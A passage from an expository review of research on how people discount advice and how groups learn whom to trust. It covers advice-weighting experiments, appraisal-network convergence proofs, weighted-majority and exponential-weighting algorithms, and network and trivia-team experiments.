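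In the model, listeners ignore how much a speaker has already heard, but real listeners may not. *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* reports experiments in which participants watched team members vote one after another between two designs. Participants considered speaking order and social status when judging whether later voters were just following earlier ones. If members of a discussion group reason this way about estimates, the late-speaker effect should be weaker than in the simulations.

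### How much people discount advice

Psychologists had measured discounting long before the 2018 model, by recording people's estimates before and after they saw an adviser's.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. For each question, the students then saw an estimate from a different adviser, drawn at random from 50 other people's answers, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. On average they gave the advice a weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 had an average below 0.5, which would be equal weighting. Equal weighting would have been reasonable, since the advisers were fellow students and presumably about as accurate. More knowledgeable students discounted the advice more. The students never saw the correct answers, so these weights show how people treat strangers' advice before they can judge how accurate it has been.

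*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 data sets with about 17,300 participants. On average, people moved their first guesses 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise. Even advisers who sounded like experts therefore got slightly less weight on average than the participant's own first guess.

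Soll and Larrick (2009) observed that people tend either to choose one of the two estimates or to average them, so a person's average weight may not match what they do on any one question. Someone who ignores the advice on seven questions and adopts it on three has an average weight of 0.3 without ever moving 30% of the way. The gradual weights in the 2018 model therefore describe a person's behaviour over many questions better than they describe any single revision. Soll and Larrick also used a model to compare the two strategies, taking account of how much the two people differ in accuracy, how likely the participant is to spot the better one and how much their information overlaps. They found that averaging was more effective. One reason is that the average of two independent, unbiased estimates is more accurate than the better person's estimate alone, unless one person's typical error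 is more than about 1.7 times the other's.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, suggest that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. But in an experiment in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants often ignored advice when they revised their own estimate, yet averaged when they combined two other people's estimates, although the feedback about past accuracy was identical. Neither unequal access to reasons nor a belief in one's own superiority adequately explained the difference.

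### How people learn from an adviser's record

Yaniv and Kleinberger also studied how advisers gain and lose a reputation. They measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. Participants quickly formed an opinion of an adviser and distinguished good advisers from poor ones, but they discounted advice from both. Advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. As Bailey and colleagues describe the argument, people are averse to risk, so the danger of bad advice matters more to them than the benefit of good advice.

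The 2018 rule lacks this asymmetry because its steps up and down are equal. If the step down were twice as large, a peer would have to win more than two thirds of the comparisons to gain weight in the long run. With independent, normally distributed errors and no margin, this would require the peer's typical error to be less than about 58% of the member's own.

Moussaïd, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Reach and speed of judgment propagation in the laboratory*, observed learning round by round. In each round, the 100 participants watched 50 moving dots and estimated the direction in which some of the dots were moving together. They then saw a partner's estimate, could revise their own and learned the correct angle. Each participant went through six pairings of 15 rounds each, in which the researchers varied how hard the task was for each person.

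When participants had a medium task and their partner an easy one, 72% ignored the partner in the first round, but 85% adopted the partner's answer in the last round. The change took only a few rounds. When both had the hard task, participants ignored their partner in almost every round, although the two were equally good. When participants had a hard task and their partner a medium one, the partner was more accurate, but participants still didn't consistently adopt the partner's answer.

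The researchers fitted a model in which each participant keeps a running score for their partner. After each round, the score changes by

own error − ω × partner's error

Below a score of 15°, the participant ignores the partner. Between 15° and 55°, the participant moves halfway to the partner's estimate, and above 55° adopts it. The model fit best with ω = 2, meaning that participants counted a partner's errors double. With ω = 1, it could not fully reproduce how accurate people became.

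Suppose a participant is wrong by 50° and the partner by 10°. The partner's score rises by 30°, and a second such round takes it to 60°, enough for the participant to adopt the partner's answers. If the partner is then wrong by 40° and the participant by 20°, the score falls by 60° and returns to zero. In the long run the score rises only if the partner's average error is less than half the participant's, so an equally good partner never gains influence.

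This model fits the same behaviour as the 2018 rule, but it takes account of the size of errors, so a single very bad estimate can cancel many small wins. Its discount also grows with the partner's error instead of being a fixed margin. The factor of 2 therefore supports the general idea of discounting but doesn't determine the value of α.

Counting a partner's errors double also slows the spread of good judgement through intermediaries. In a second study, the team arranged 20 chains of six people. The first person in each chain had the easy task and the other five had the hard one, and each person saw only their predecessor's final estimates. The first person's judgement reached the second after two rounds, the third after four and the fourth after about eight, but it rarely reached the last two within 15 rounds. The third person cannot see that the second is worth following until the second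 has learned to follow the first, and by then the third has already counted the second's early errors double. In simulations, small copying errors alone limited the first person's influence to a distance of about ten people, while copying errors and discounting together limited it to three or four.

### Does the human habit help groups?

The 2018 simulations suggest that discounting peers' estimates is useful only when the peers have heard one another before they speak. In the experiment with pairs, the partners' estimates came from people who had done the task alone. Participants still discounted these estimates, although they were a fair sample of the partners' skill and needed no correction.

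More feedback may not correct this. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people do a similar task with seven artificial advisers, who differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence matched it. In the first experiment, participants completed 54 trials with each adviser and saw the correct answer every time. They gave different advisers different weights, which generally improved their results. But they still relied on their own judgement more than was optimal given the same information, and their results suffered most when the adviser was good. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants their own accuracy and each adviser's. The errors persisted, so not knowing the advisers' skill could not have been the main cause.

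*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but argues that their caution is a habit from outside the laboratory, where trusting the wrong person can do great harm. In experiments described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), by contrast, participants had unrealistically high expectations of their advisers and did not fully correct these expectations as they learned more. Giving participants accurate expectations at the start removed the bias.

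Moussaïd and colleagues called for experiments with real discussion groups to test their predictions. In some of the trivia teams that Askarisichani and colleagues studied, influence came to match accuracy early in the series, which fits the broad prediction that people learn from results whom to follow. The finding does not show whether discounting made these teams more accurate, or whether people who spoke late gained more influence than their skill justified.

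## Conditions under which appraisals provably converge to skill

Moussaïd and colleagues showed in simulations that small groups can learn good influence weights. Researchers have proved when members' appraisals (their estimates of one another's skill) lead a team to divide up its work correctly.

The proofs formalise *transactive memory*, a psychological idea that Daniel Wegner and colleagues introduced in 1985 in a chapter on close relationships. In a couple or team with a transactive memory, each person has their own knowledge and they share an understanding of who knows what, so they can pass a task to the person best able to do it. Teams with a well-developed transactive memory tend to perform better. Mei, Friedkin and colleagues (2018) note that most research treats the way members acquire this understanding as a "black box", and they model it with equations in *Dynamic Models of Appraisal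 Networks Explaining Collective Learning*.

### A team that divides its work

One of their examples is a team that watches security cameras for intruders. Member i has a share x_i of the team's total skill and watches a share v_i of the screens. The member's performance p_i is the chance that they spot an intruder who appears on one of their screens:

p_i = f(x_i/v_i)

The function f rises with x_i/v_i but flattens out. Members with more skill do better, and any member does worse with more screens to watch.

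The team catches the most intruders when each member's share of the screens equals their share of the skill. The team's detection rate is the average of f(x_i/v_i) over all screens. Because f flattens out, this average is at most f of the average ratio, which is x_1 + … + x_n = 1. The detection rate is therefore at most f(1), and the team reaches this maximum only when x_i/v_i is the same for everyone.

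In the simplest version of the model, a manager sees everyone's results and adjusts the workloads:

rate of change of v_i = v_i × (p_i − average performance, weighted by workload)

This is the *replicator equation* from evolutionary game theory, in which a type of individual becomes more common when its fitness is above the population average. Mei and colleagues prove that the workloads converge to the members' skills if every member starts with some work.

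Members' shares of the workload converge to their shares of skill because performance falls as workload grows. Suppose three members have skills of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and start with equal numbers of screens. The first member does best, so the manager gives them more screens. Each extra screen lowers the first member's detection rate, while the others improve as they lose screens. The transfers stop when all three perform equally well, which happens when they have 50%, 30% and 20% of the screens. If performance did not depend on workload, the first member would stay above average and end up with every screen.

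### How members revise their appraisals

In the second version there is no manager, and the members' appraisals determine the workloads. Let a_ij be member i's appraisal of member j's share of the skill, so that each member's appraisals add up to 1. To divide a task, the members start with equal shares, and each member i repeatedly passes a fraction a_ij of what they hold to each member j until the shares settle. Like social power under DeGroot's rule, the final shares form a left eigenvector, but here the matrix is the appraisal matrix. The views of highly rated members therefore count for more.

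After each task, member i learns only the gap between their own performance and the quality of some part of the team's work:

g_i = p_i − (m_i1·p_1 + m_i2·p_2 + … + m_in·p_n)

Here m_ik is the share of member k's work in that part. The member then revises their appraisals:

rate of change of a_ii = a_ii × (1 − a_ii) × g_i

rate of change of a_ij = −a_ii × a_ij × g_i for each colleague j

Members who do better than the work they compare themselves with raise their self-appraisal and lower their appraisal of each colleague by the same percentage. Members who do worse do the opposite. For example, if a member's appraisals are 0.4 for themselves and 0.3 for each of two colleagues, doing better by 0.1 raises the self-appraisal at a rate of 0.024 and lowers each of the other two at a rate of 0.012.

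Members do not need to know whose work they are comparing theirs with. But each member's appraisals of colleagues all change by the same percentage, so members never learn from this feedback that one colleague is better than another.

### Who must observe whom

The *observation network* has an arrow from member i to member k if i's comparison includes k's work. Mei and colleagues prove that the workloads converge to the members' skills if this network is *strongly connected*, meaning that a path of arrows leads from every member to every other. Members may react to feedback at different speeds, as long as nobody's speed drops towards zero.

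The network matters because learning normally stops only when every gap is zero, meaning each member performs as well as the average of the work they observe. The best performer must then observe only people who perform equally well, and the same is true of those people. If following the arrows from the best performer leads to everyone, the whole team must perform equally well, so everyone's workload matches their skill.

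The appraisals themselves can still be wrong. With skills of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the team may end up with these appraisals:

| | Of member 1 | Of member 2 | Of member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1's appraisal | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Member 2's appraisal | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Member 3's appraisal | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

These appraisals produce workloads of exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, even though member 1 overrates themselves and rates members 2 and 3 equally, and member 3 rates members 1 and 2 equally. The errors cancel out when the team divides the work.

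If the observation network is not strongly connected, even the workloads can stay wrong. Suppose members 2 and 3 compare themselves with member 1, who sees only their own results and so never finds a gap. Everyone rates their two colleagues equally, and member 1's self-appraisal is 0.5. Member 3 keeps doing worse than member 1, so member 3's self-appraisal falls towards zero. But members 1 and 2 never learn to give member 3 less work than they give each other, so member 3 ends up with 24% of the work but only 20% of the skill.

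### When members talk about one another

In the third version, members also discuss their appraisals. Each member moves towards a weighted average of everybody's appraisals, as in DeGroot's model, and gives each colleague's opinion a weight equal to their appraisal of that colleague. The influence weight w_ij therefore equals the appraisal a_ij, so influence converges to skill if appraisals do.

With such talk, the observation network needs only one *globally reachable* member, whom everyone else can reach by following the arrows. All members then come to agree on everyone's true share of the skill, however fast they talk relative to how fast they learn from feedback. In the example above, member 1 is globally reachable, so the team learns even though member 1 gets no useful feedback.

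Discussion spreads what each member has learned from their own results. For example, when member 3 shares a low self-appraisal, the other two can give member 3 less work. If members get no feedback, exchanging appraisals makes the appraisals more alike but adds no information about skill, and the workloads stay the same.

Members' appraisals of one another can be inconsistent. For example, Ann may think Bob is at least as good as she is, and Bob may think Carol is at least as good as he is, while Ann thinks Carol is worse than she is. In simulations by Mei and colleagues, discussion also removed these inconsistencies, which persisted when members did not talk.

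The theorem about talk depends on a conjecture that no appraisal gradually shrinks to zero. Mei and colleagues proved the conjecture for teams that exchange appraisals fast enough compared with how fast they learn from feedback. For other cases, they ran 27,000 simulations of seven-person teams with random starting appraisals and found no exception, but simulations of limited length cannot rule out an appraisal that approaches zero very slowly.

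### How learning fails

Mei and colleagues also simulated six-person teams that broke one of the model's assumptions. When the observation network had too few connections, the appraisals settled but the workloads did not match the members' skills. In 100 sets of simulations with seven-person teams, workloads matched skills sooner on average when members observed more of their colleagues.

Teams also failed to learn when members stayed attached to their first appraisals, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Even if the workloads matched everyone's skill and all gaps were zero, this attachment would pull the appraisals back towards their starting values. The team settles where this pull balances the effect of new results, usually with some members still doing too much work. Mei and colleagues conclude that teams should avoid such attachment. Their simulation shows that it can prevent learning,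 but not how much of it a team can tolerate.

The third change was to assign work by popularity, so that each member's workload was the average of everyone's appraisals of them. This counts all opinions equally, including those of members whom nobody rates highly. With the appraisals in the table above, the workloads would be 0.44, 0.34 and 0.22 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the simulations, teams using this rule could fail to learn if they did not talk. Teams that talked still succeeded, because once everyone has the same appraisals, popularity and the eigenvector give the same workloads.

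### Appraising colleagues directly

A member who observes a colleague's work would normally form an opinion about that colleague in particular. Huang, Paccagnan and colleagues (2020), in *Assign and Appraise*, model this with the following rule:

rate of change of a_ij = a_ij × (p_j − average performance that i sees, weighted by i's appraisals)

Each member now applies a replicator equation to the people they observe, including themselves. They raise their appraisal of anyone who performs better than the average of these people and lower it for anyone who performs worse. Meanwhile, members continually pass work to one another in proportion to their appraisals. Performance again falls as workload grows, and the team does best when everyone performs equally well.

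The researchers prove that the workloads converge to the best division for pairs who appraise each other and for teams whose members all start with the same appraisals. For other strongly connected teams, the proof assumes that a quantity in the equations stays bounded, as it did in 27,000 simulations of six-person teams.

As in the earlier model, members can divide work correctly without judging one another correctly. Suppose that two people have skills of 0.6 and 0.4 and performance (x_i/v_i)^γ, with the same γ between 0 and 1, and that each starts by crediting themselves with 80% of the skill. They end up dividing the work 60 to 40, matching their skills, but the first claims 84% of the skill and the second 76%. The first holds more work but passes on a smaller fraction of it, so each gives the other the same amount. Feedback can't remove their disagreement, because in this model the ratio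 a_11·a_22 ÷ (a_12·a_21) never changes.

When work is assigned by popularity in this model, a member who starts with a small workload can never get a larger share of the work than the fraction of the team that appraises them. In a team of six, such a member appraised only by themselves and one colleague gets at most a third of the work, even with 60% of the skill. If everyone appraises everyone, however, assigning work by popularity provably leads to the best division.

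### Does discussion have a similar brake?

Members of a discussion group usually share influence over a judgement rather than a workload, so their performance need not fall as their influence grows. An expert's independent estimate is just as accurate whether one colleague adopts it or ten do. If performance does not fall, the replicator equation eventually gives all the influence to the best member. Suppose one member is right 70% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and all three start with equal influence. If each discussion counts as one unit of time, the best member's share relative to each colleague's grows by a factor of e^(0.1) per discussion. After 45 discussions, the best member has about 98% of the influence.

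This can make the group less accurate, because a good weighted average usually beats even the best member.

In some groups, demand for one member's opinion may limit how influential that member becomes. A committee member whom everyone consults on every question has less time to prepare each answer, so their accuracy may fall. This is less likely in the many groups that discuss questions requiring little preparation.

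A group could also create a brake by judging members on their contribution to its error instead of their own accuracy. If v_j is now member j's share of the final judgement and members' errors are independent, the covariance of member j's error with the group's error is v_jσ_j². This covariance grows with the member's influence, so their measured performance gets worse as they gain influence, just as a guard's does with more screens. If the group used the manager's rule to shift influence away from members with high values of v_jσ_j², the shares would converge to the inverse-variance weights that minimise error. The measure Budescu and Chen used to weight forecasters is similar, since it scores people higher for improving the crowd's accuracy.

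Members would still have to estimate these contributions from a limited number of questions. Mei and colleagues model feedback without noise and leave noisy observation and limited memory to future work. The theorems therefore show which networks allow a team to learn, but not how many discussions it needs. Researchers have tested a related model on data from human teams.

### A guarantee without a brake

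Computer scientists have studied a problem closer to discussion, in which a group or program must combine the predictions of several advisers without knowing which of them are good. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992), all advisers start with a weight of 1 and the group follows the weighted majority. Whenever the group makes a mistake, it multiplies the weight of every adviser who was wrong by a fixed number below 1.

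This approach needs no assumptions about the questions or the advisers. Suppose that the multiplier is one half. Each time the group is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to at most three quarters of what it was. After M mistakes by a group with n advisers, the total is at most n × (3/4)^M. If the best adviser has made m mistakes, their weight alone is at least (1/2)^m. Combining the two gives

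M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n)

With four advisers, the best of whom makes 9 mistakes, the group makes at most 26.

A smoother version, *exponential weighting*, has a better guarantee. The group scores each adviser's loss on every question between 0 (right) and 1 (wrong), and gives each adviser a weight proportional to

exp(−η × adviser's total loss so far)

The learning rate η determines how quickly bad results reduce an adviser's weight. The group either averages the advisers' predictions using these weights or picks one adviser at random, with probability proportional to the adviser's weight.

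The guarantee again comes from following the total weight. On each question, the total shrinks to at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value, where ℓ is the advisers' weighted average loss. After T questions it must still be at least as large as the best adviser's weight. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

group's loss − best adviser's loss ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8

When the group picks at random, its loss means its expected loss. The right-hand side is smallest, at √((T/2) ln n), when η = √(8 ln n/T). *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this bound from a 2006 textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi.

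For four advisers and 45 questions, as in the trivia teams, the best learning rate is about 0.5, so each mistake reduces an adviser's weight by about 39% before the weights are rescaled. The group can expect at most 5.6 more mistakes than the best adviser, or about one in eight questions. With 450 questions the limit is 17.7, or one in 25. If the group does not know how many questions it will face, it can lower the learning rate as it goes. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) shows that the limit is then √(T ln n), or 7.9 mistakes over 45 questions.

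*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) shows that no method can guarantee a smaller constant in front of the square root as the numbers of advisers and questions grow. But this bound is for the worst case, and a group may do much better when one adviser is clearly ahead.

The learning rate limits how much the group reacts to luck. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) points out that at an infinite learning rate, the group follows whoever has the best record so far. This works well if the lead rarely changes, but if two advisers keep overtaking each other, the group may keep switching to the one who is about to be wrong.

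Under exponential weighting, an adviser who stays more accurate than the others eventually gets almost all the weight. The guarantee still holds because it compares the group only with its best single adviser. A group that meets it can therefore do worse than a good weighted average.

The method also needs every adviser's result on every question, whereas members in the model by Mei and colleagues need only compare themselves with part of the team. In an ordinary discussion, a member who stays silent produces no result to record, so the group would have to collect everyone's independent answers first.

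## Experiments with people who see the correct answers

Members of most groups rely on memory and whatever feedback they get, unlike a program that applies exponential weighting. Two experiments from 2020 showed people the correct answer after every question and tracked how their influence on one another changed. In one, participants exchanged numbers without talking, and some could choose whom to follow. The other is the trivia experiment with teams that communicated by chat.

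### Choosing whom to follow

Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, ran a network experiment with 719 people and a feedback experiment with 702. All the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They worked in groups of 12 for 20 rounds. In each round they saw a scatter plot and estimated the correlation between its two variables, on a scale from 0 to 1. They earned more for more accurate final estimates.

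The researchers created differences in skill by varying the quality of the plots people saw. Everyone in a group saw a plot with the same true correlation, but the plots came in three levels of quality, depending on the number of points and on whether there were outliers or a curve. Each participant stayed at one level for ten rounds. At round 11 the researchers reshuffled the levels, so a participant who had been a reliable guide could become a poor one. Participants did not know which level they or anyone else had.

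Participants began each round by making an independent estimate. Those in connected groups then saw the estimates of up to three others and could revise their own while watching the others revise theirs in real time. Everyone then submitted a final estimate.

In the network experiment, some participants worked alone, some had three fixed, randomly assigned neighbours, and some could choose after each round which three people to follow next. All of them received feedback on their performance. In the feedback experiment, everyone could choose whom to follow except a comparison group who worked alone. Some of the connected participants saw no scores, some saw only their own, and some saw everybody's.

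The table shows how much each change reduced error. The "adapted rounds" are 6–10 and 16–20, after participants had time to find good people to follow. Group error is the distance between the truth and the average of the 12 final estimates.

| Comparison | Individual error, all rounds | Individual error, adapted rounds | Group error, all rounds | Group error, adapted rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
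| Chosen instead of fixed neighbours | 17% | 36% | 18% | 40% |
| Own score instead of no scores | 7% | 21% | 11% | 29% |
| Everybody's scores instead of own score | 20% | 32% | 16% | 29% |

The reductions of 7% and 11% could be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. The figures for all rounds are the fairer measure of what a group gains, because they include the rounds in which it is still learning.

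*The Wisdom of the Network* (Almaatouq, Noriega Campero and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the same paper, gives the reductions on the 0-to-1 scale. Choosing neighbours lowered individual error by 0.038 over all rounds and by 0.053 in the adapted rounds, so the reduction in the other ten rounds was about 0.02. Most of the benefit came after participants had spent five rounds finding out whom to follow.

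The two experiments share one condition, in which participants could choose their neighbours and see everybody's scores. Individual errors in the two sets of groups differed by 0.0025, well within what chance would produce. This is a useful replication with new participants, although the same researchers ran both experiments with the same task.

Fixed networks helped too. Their group error was 0.047 lower than that of people who worked alone, although their initial estimates were no better. In a network where everyone sees three people and three people see them, the group's average stays the same if all members move the same fraction of the way towards their neighbours. For the average to get closer to the truth, less accurate participants have to move a larger fraction of the way than accurate ones.

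### Who gained followers

Participants who could see everybody's scores tended to follow the high scorers. The correlation between a participant's number of followers and their cumulative score was 0.62 in this condition, compared with 0.3 when participants saw only their own score and 0.2 when they saw no scores. Some correlation remains without scores because participants who feel sure of their own estimates can compare other people's with them.

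A few people came to dominate these networks. Almaatouq and colleagues measured this with a centralisation index, which is 0 if everyone has the same number of followers and 1 if everyone follows the same single person. In groups with feedback, the index averaged 0.58 before the reshuffle. If all 12 members follow three people each, an index of 0.58 means the most popular member has about eight of a possible 11 followers.

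The correlation of 0.62 probably overstates how well popularity matched skill, if skill means accuracy before seeing others' estimates. Participants earned money for their final estimates, so a good score partly reflected whom they had listened to. Only 60% of the people who were best in their group before seeing others' estimates were also the best afterwards. Similarly, in the simulations by Moussaïd and colleagues, members who spoke late looked more skilled because they had already heard the others. Here everyone could benefit from seeing others' estimates, but those with well-informed neighbours benefited most.

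Seeing correct answers wasn't enough to make groups improve over time. Participants with three fixed neighbours received feedback and could have learned to listen to the best of them. But Almaatouq and colleagues show in the earlier version that these participants' advantage over people working alone did not grow from round to round, perhaps because three neighbours may not include anyone skilled enough to deserve more influence. The groups that did improve, both before and after the reshuffle, could choose their neighbours and saw at least their own scores.

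The researchers also simulated groups whose members rewire their connections by a fixed rule. Write π_i for the gap between member i's recent average error and that of the best member. Member i drops a connection to member j with probability

√(π_i × π_j)

and then picks a replacement, choosing each candidate k with a probability proportional to (1 − π_k)². If π_i is 0.16 and π_j is 0.25, the chance of dropping the connection is 0.2. The best member has a gap of 0 and never drops anyone.

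As the simulated members received noisier information about one another's performance, the group's advantage over the plain average of independent estimates shrank until it disappeared. The best number of past rounds for members to consider depended on how often the quality of information changed. Members who reacted quickly did better when it was reshuffled frequently, while those who reacted slowly eventually reached lower errors when it was stable.

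### Holding on to a good estimate

Following high scorers can't explain the whole gain. If everyone copied the best member, the group could not do better than that member. But in the adapted rounds, the average of all 12 members in groups with chosen neighbours had 16% less error than the best person in groups whose members worked alone with feedback. It was also 39% less variable.

Even the best members gained from seeing others' estimates. In the network experiment, the people with the best final estimates reduced their error by about 20%, whether their neighbours were fixed or chosen. In the feedback experiment, they reduced it by 30% when they saw everybody's scores and by 21% when they saw only their own. Without scores, the reduction was 15%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. These figures overstate the benefit, because selecting people by their final estimates favours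 those for whom the exchange went well. The people with the best initial estimates improved by 7% in the network experiment and by 12% in the feedback experiment when they saw everybody's scores. They did not improve when they saw only their own score or no scores.

A group's best member can gain because they are not the best on every question. To do so, they need to keep their own estimate when it is good and revise it when it is bad. To see whether participants did this, Almaatouq and colleagues calculated a self-weight for each revision, defined as 1 minus the weight on advice, where the advice is the average of the neighbours' estimates.

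Participants with more accurate initial estimates tended to have higher self-weights, in both fixed and changing networks. Their initial estimates therefore counted for more in the group's average, even if nobody gained a follower. When participants saw their own score or everyone's scores, this link between accuracy and self-weight strengthened over the rounds and recovered gradually after the reshuffle.

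This mechanism differs from learning who is skilled, because the self-weight can change from one question to the next. It may also explain why people who saw only their own score improved in the adapted rounds, since they could learn a lot from it about when to trust themselves, even though they learned little about their neighbours.

### Do people average what they see?

The self-weight formula treats a participant as if they averaged their own estimate with their neighbours' average. In *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026) reanalysed the data and found that this is often a poor description.

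In one example, a participant first estimated a correlation of 0.63, then saw estimates of 0.58, 0.14 and 0.30, which average 0.34. The participant's final estimate was 0.45, which gives a self-weight of 0.38. The true correlation was 0.09, so moving toward the others' average reduced the participant's error, and moving closer to it would have reduced the error more.

Another participant started at 0.14 and saw neighbours' estimates of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.75, which average 0.38. Their final estimate was 0.10, which is further from that average, so the formula gives a self-weight of 1.16. This makes it look as if the participant rejected their neighbours' views, although they may have moved towards the closest estimate, 0.05.

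Denton and colleagues compared averaging with a model in which a person usually adopts one of the estimates in front of them, with small errors. The person is more likely to adopt an estimate that is close to others, and gives extra weight to their own. The researchers fitted the models to the odd-numbered rounds, about 9,900 revisions, and tested them on a similar number from the even-numbered rounds. By the standard measure of fit, the adoption model predicted revisions better than averaging did in all five conditions with neighbours.

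If people look for clusters, a neighbour's influence weight depends on who else agrees with them as well as on their reputation. A skilled member whose estimate is unlike anyone else's may then have little influence when the group needs it most.

In the fitted models, participants weighted their own estimate about 3 to 15 times as heavily as each neighbour's, depending on the model and condition. With three neighbours, they therefore gave their own estimate roughly 0.5 to 0.8 of the total weight, whereas four equally accurate people should each give their own only 0.25. The ratio was lowest when participants could choose their neighbours and see how accurate they were. Other measures of fit gave much higher ratios, largely because participants often left their estimates unchanged.

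Participants therefore responded to skill mainly by choosing good neighbours, and then still gave them less weight than they deserved.

### Teams that talk

The chat teams in the trivia experiment by Askarisichani and colleagues had a harder job because they had no list of members' scores and had to remember who had been right. But a member who knew the answer could explain why it was correct.

The 45 questions covered science and technology, history and mythology, and literature and media. Each had four possible answers, and teams had two minutes to answer. Individuals working alone answered about half of the questions correctly, compared with a quarter by guessing. After their discussion, teams could consult one of four AI agents, but this lowered their score even if the agent was right, so members had a reason to work out which teammates knew the answer.

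The correlation of 0.35 between members' accuracy and the influence that teammates reported at the end is a rough estimate. With 124 people, its uncertainty range is about 0.2 to 0.5 if we treat teammates' results as independent, which they are not.

Pooling all the teams also weakens the correlation, even if each team ranks its own members correctly. Influence is relative to a team, since each member has 100 chips to divide, but accuracy is not. Someone who is right 60% of the time should therefore have a lot of influence among weak teammates and little among strong ones.

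The size of the effect is more informative than the correlation. In the researchers' regression, the average weight that a member receives from each teammate is

0.13 + 0.20 × share of questions the member answered correctly alone

A member who is right 70% of the time therefore gets a weight of 0.27, and one who is right 40% of the time gets 0.21, so the better member has about 1.3 times as much influence.

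The log-odds rule gives a much larger difference. If members answer independently and wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the best weight for a member who is right with probability p on a four-option question is log(3p/(1 − p)). This is 1.95 for the better member and 0.69 for the weaker one, or 2.8 times as much. The comparison is inexact because chance variation in members' measured accuracy makes the estimated regression slope flatter than the true one, and because members reported influence after a discussion rather than weights in a vote. Still, the gap suggests that teams ranked members in roughly the right order but treated them too equally.

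A member may also be an expert in only one of the subjects. If teammates follow her on literature and ignore her on science, they are using her skill well, but her chips show only average influence.

Weaker members divided their chips more evenly than stronger ones. The researchers measured unevenness by adding up the squared differences between each of a member's four weights and 0.25. This total rose with the member's accuracy, from 0.10 at 0% to 0.17 at 100%. If members give one person more chips and divide the rest evenly, a member who is right half of the time would give that person 57 chips, and one who is right 80% of the time would give 59. A team's overall accuracy did not predict how evenly its members divided their chips.

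Askarisichani and colleagues interpret this as evidence that weaker members are less able to recognise experts. But the measure includes the chips that members keep for themselves, so a strong member who rarely needs help and keeps most of the chips will have an uneven distribution even without judging teammates correctly. Separating these explanations would require looking only at how members divide chips among their teammates.

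### Three models of how members revise their weights

The researchers then built three models to predict how the chips would change, each adding one assumption to the last. Let s_j be member j's share of the team's correct individual answers so far. In a team whose members are right 70%, 58%, 49% and 36% of the time, the shares are 0.33, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.17.

The *differentiation* model assumes that everyone moves towards weights that match these shares:

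new w_ij = (1 − τ) × old w_ij + τ × s_j

The number τ sets the speed of change, and the researchers set it to 0.4. If a member gives the best teammate a weight of 0.25, the next report will be 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.33 = 0.28.

The *differentiation and reversion* model adds the assumption that weaker members distinguish less between people. Member i now moves towards

s_i × s_j + (1 − s_i) × 1/4

This is a mixture of weights that match accuracy and equal weights. More accurate members rely more on the weights that match accuracy. If members' accuracy does not change, the two models lead to the following weights in the example team.

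| | Weight on the 70% member | Weight on the 36% member |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiation, all members | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| With reversion, given by the 70% member | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| With reversion, given by the 36% member | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Reversion makes everybody's weights nearly equal, including the best member's. The four shares add up to 1, so on average only a quarter of the mixture depends on accuracy, and the other three quarters are equal weights.

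The *differentiation, reversion and perceived expertise* model assumes that people overrate confident teammates. It multiplies each member's accuracy by their self-weight and uses the resulting shares instead of s. If the weakest member, with 36% accuracy, has a self-weight of 0.5 and the others have 0.25, the weakest member's product is 18 and the strongest member's is 17.5, so the weakest member appears to be the best. The researchers prove that the weights become equal in the long run if all members are equally accurate.

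The models were tested on one-step and longer forecasts. For one-step forecasts, a model received the team's latest reported weights and everyone's accuracy so far, and predicted the next reported weights. For longer forecasts, it received only the team's first reported weights and members' accuracy, and predicted all later reported weights.

Each added assumption made the predictions more accurate, and the model with all three did best. In the one-step forecasts, however, it barely beat a prediction of no change after the fourth report, because the weights were almost constant from then on. Its advantage was much clearer in the longer forecasts, which could not use recent reports.

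The success of reversion fits the evidence that teams weighted members too equally. Members gave themselves somewhat more than 25 chips on average, but a table with 0.25 in every cell was already a competitive prediction. A model that keeps weights close to equal therefore starts with an advantage, whatever the reason for the equality. The reason could be weak members' poor judgement, politeness, or members' uncertainty about a short record.

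In one of the rival models, members compare their own performance with the team's, using a rule adapted from work by Mei and colleagues. The researchers call this model "reflected appraisal", which is misleading because members in it do not respond to their past influence. The rule predicted the next report no better than assuming constant weights.

The rule may have failed because it changes all of a member's weights on teammates by the same percentage, even though members of the chat teams knew each teammate's answer and could learn that one was better than another. Its failure is not evidence against the idea that members adjust their self-weight to their past influence, because this experiment did not test that idea with that model.

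Machine-learning models, which could also use the content and timing of chat messages, predicted slightly better than the psychological models. In a linear model, the previous weights had by far the largest coefficients, followed by members' accuracy and then the text of the messages. Many members wrote little because they did not know the answer, which may explain why the messages added so little.

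### Recognising the best member

For decades, psychologists had already studied the simpler question of whether a group can identify its best member and whether it then uses that knowledge.

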